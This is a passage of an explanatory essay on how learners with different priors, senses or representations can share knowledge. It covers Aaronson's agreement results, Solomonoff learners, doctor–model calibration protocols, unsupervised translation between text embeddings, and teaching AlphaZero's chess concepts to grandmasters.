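People can agree without telling each other much of what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and discuss whether the results match. Both put the chance at 50%, so they agree at once, although either could settle the question if the other revealed their result. Aaronson deliberately ignores whether the agreed estimate is right, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when that estimate is approximately correct.

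Conversations between ideal reasoners are also very unlike human ones. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If both are ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate after her reply to be 90% on average.

Calculating such replies is much harder than sending them. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners by adding a little random noise to their messages to hide small errors. The time it takes doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). If δ and ε are both 0.1, that expression equals a billion, so the procedure would take something like 2 to the power of a billion steps. Aaronson accepts that it isn't practical.

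### Do two universal priors count as a common prior?

Two Solomonoff learners on different machines don't have a common prior. For example, until step one million, the learners on the ordinary machine and the grue machine disagreed strongly about whether the 0s would change to 1s. They had seen the same 0s, so neither had any evidence that the other lacked. They could tell each other their odds and still disagree, because the two averages in Aumann's proof would use different weights.

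Once two different learners have watched the same computable world for long enough, they assign nearly the same probabilities to its whole future. They could then use these probabilities as an approximate common prior for whatever each later learns separately. But the grue learners would have to wait until step one million, and other pairs far longer.

Perhaps reasonable learners should rely less on their own priors. Aaronson discusses an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that traces differences between people's priors to causes such as genes. If you know that you would have held the opposite opinion with different genes, it is hard to see why you should trust the one you have. Two Solomonoff learners could try to follow this advice by averaging over all the machines they might have had. But they would need to weight the machines, and Müller's failed search for a natural machine suggests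 that there is no neutral way to choose the weights.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption of a common prior. It defines a "prior distance" between two agents, which is zero exactly when they have a common prior, and reports that agents can find a common prior with high probability however far apart they start. This may help people and machines that want to cooperate, but Solomonoff's theory gives a learner no reason to give up its prior for a compromise.

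### Doctors and their software

Bounded learners can do without a common prior if they get enough feedback. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, consider a doctor and a computer model that assess a new patient each day. The model has learned from many more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as a patient's reaction to touch. They take turns giving a probability, for example that the patient has a certain disease, until the two numbers are close. Then both receive the true outcome.

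Collina and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a condition called conversation calibration. The model meets it if, across all the days on which the doctor said 40% and the model then replied 60%, 60% of the patients have the disease, and if the same holds for every other pair of numbers and every round. The doctor has to meet a matching condition. Ideal reasoners with a correct prior meet the condition automatically. Much simpler learners can meet it too, and an efficient method can make any existing model meet it approximately.

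If both sides meet the condition, over enough days their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, for much the same reason, and it is again 1,000 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1. On those days their final predictions are also more accurate than either side's first predictions, and longer conversations improve accuracy more. The coin example doesn't contradict this, because that conversation ends before either side learns anything.

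The doctor can also name the treatment she would choose instead of giving a number. The limit is then 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in this example, where ε is now how much worse each side may consider the other's choice.

This is a good model of how learners with different senses could help each other. The doctor can't put her sense of touch into the computer, but her numbers include some of what she learns from it. The method still makes substantial assumptions, since both sides must predict the same thing, observe the outcome and have many similar cases to learn from. The theorem also doesn't show that real doctors are calibrated this way. Two species could use the method for tides, which both can feel, but not for the brightness of a star that only one of them can check.

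### Translating without a dictionary

The doctor and the model already used numbers with shared meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate between networks that represent text differently. A text embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents a passage of text. Researchers usually learn to translate between two networks from pairs of embeddings of the same passage. Jha and colleagues used no pairs, taking a million short passages from a collection of Wikipedia-based answers for one network and a million different ones for the other.

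The translator, vec2vec, converts each network's embeddings into a shared intermediate form and from there into either network's embeddings. It is trained to produce translations that a separate network cannot distinguish from real embeddings, to recover roughly the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to keep similar passages similar after translation.

To test vec2vec, the researchers translated one network's embedding of a new passage and checked whether, among 8,192 candidates, the result was closest to the other network's embedding of the same passage. Some of the networks shared a design and were nearly compatible without translation. For the 14 pairings with different designs, vec2vec found the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, while the other methods they tried did little better than guessing. In a separate test, it translated between a small network and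 one 37 times larger, finding the right passage among 1,024 candidates about 90% of the time.

As with the library of alien theories, the amount of text mattered. For one pair of networks, the translator was right 1% of the time after training on 10,000 embeddings from the source network, 81% after 50,000, and 92% after a million.

The translations got worse as the material became less familiar. On medical records, translations for the same 14 pairings were right between 1% and 60% of the time, which is still far above chance. Translations to and from CLIP, a network trained partly on images, were right between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unreliable. For two networks with different designs, only 3 of 15 attempts reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. The main results come from the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses simpler, linear translations for the same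 task.

Jha and colleagues regard their results as compelling evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which networks share a structure that others can learn and use. Their results show that two sets of internal numbers can have enough structure in common to allow translation between them. But the networks had all learned from human writing, and both samples came from the same collection, so each topic came up about equally often in both. An alien library might have long sections on subjects we have never thought about and nothing on some that we often write about. Matching the overall shape of the two libraries could then produce a fluent but wrong translation.

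### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero has less in common with human learners, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in its network that people didn't have and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

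The researchers looked for concepts by comparing the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. A concept was a weighted combination of the network's internal numbers that stayed higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder for not being distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

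After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the weaker version played new positions of the same kind at a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. Examples of a concept also helped it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games. Teaching therefore took much less training than rediscovery, though here the teacher and student were versions of the same network.

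The grandmasters couldn't copy the numbers directly, so they worked through puzzles instead. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
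| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop so that the opponent would push a pawn, then retreated the bishop and later gave up its queen for a long-term advantage. The steps were all familiar, but good players wouldn't normally combine them in that position.

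This is encouraging but weak evidence, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula applied to their counts gives at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain is probably not due to chance. However, studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters to look for unnatural moves rather than to understand the concepts. Testing a second group on a different concept from the one they studied would help settle this. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because its filter kept only ideas that had already proved teachable.

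Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that the experiment covered only standard chess. That paper studies a different chess network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops closer to amateur level when the pieces start in shuffled positions. If AlphaZero's concepts were similarly narrow, its students would have learned something about familiar positions rather than about chess in general. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites broader evidence from Go, a 2023 study by Shin and others which found that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared. Those players had years to study the programs' games, but nobody controlled what they learned from them.

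### What can't fit in a message

A short message can remove some of the largest differences between learners. Species B could tap out the star's 20-bit pattern on the ground in a minute, and species A, which can't see the star, would then predict it as well as B does. The human who couldn't predict the alien's pseudorandom stream needed only the 256-bit seed to do so. In Raz's problem, working out the hidden string in a reasonable time takes far more memory than storing it after being told.

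Predictions are the easiest knowledge to pass on, because the receiver can check them without knowing where they came from. Procedures are also easy to pass on if the receiver can follow instructions and has enough time to carry them out. Compact concepts may take only a few examples to teach, especially when they are natural latents, which the receiver has probably partly learned already.

The ability that produced a result is much harder to pass on than the result itself. If the star changes its pattern, A has to wait for B to tell it again, or build its own light sensor. A grandmaster can learn from AlphaZero that a queen sacrifice is worth considering, but at the board he can't search through as many continuations as AlphaZero does before choosing a move. Some results are also too long for a short message, such as an alien theory that consists of a million facts and has no shorter description.
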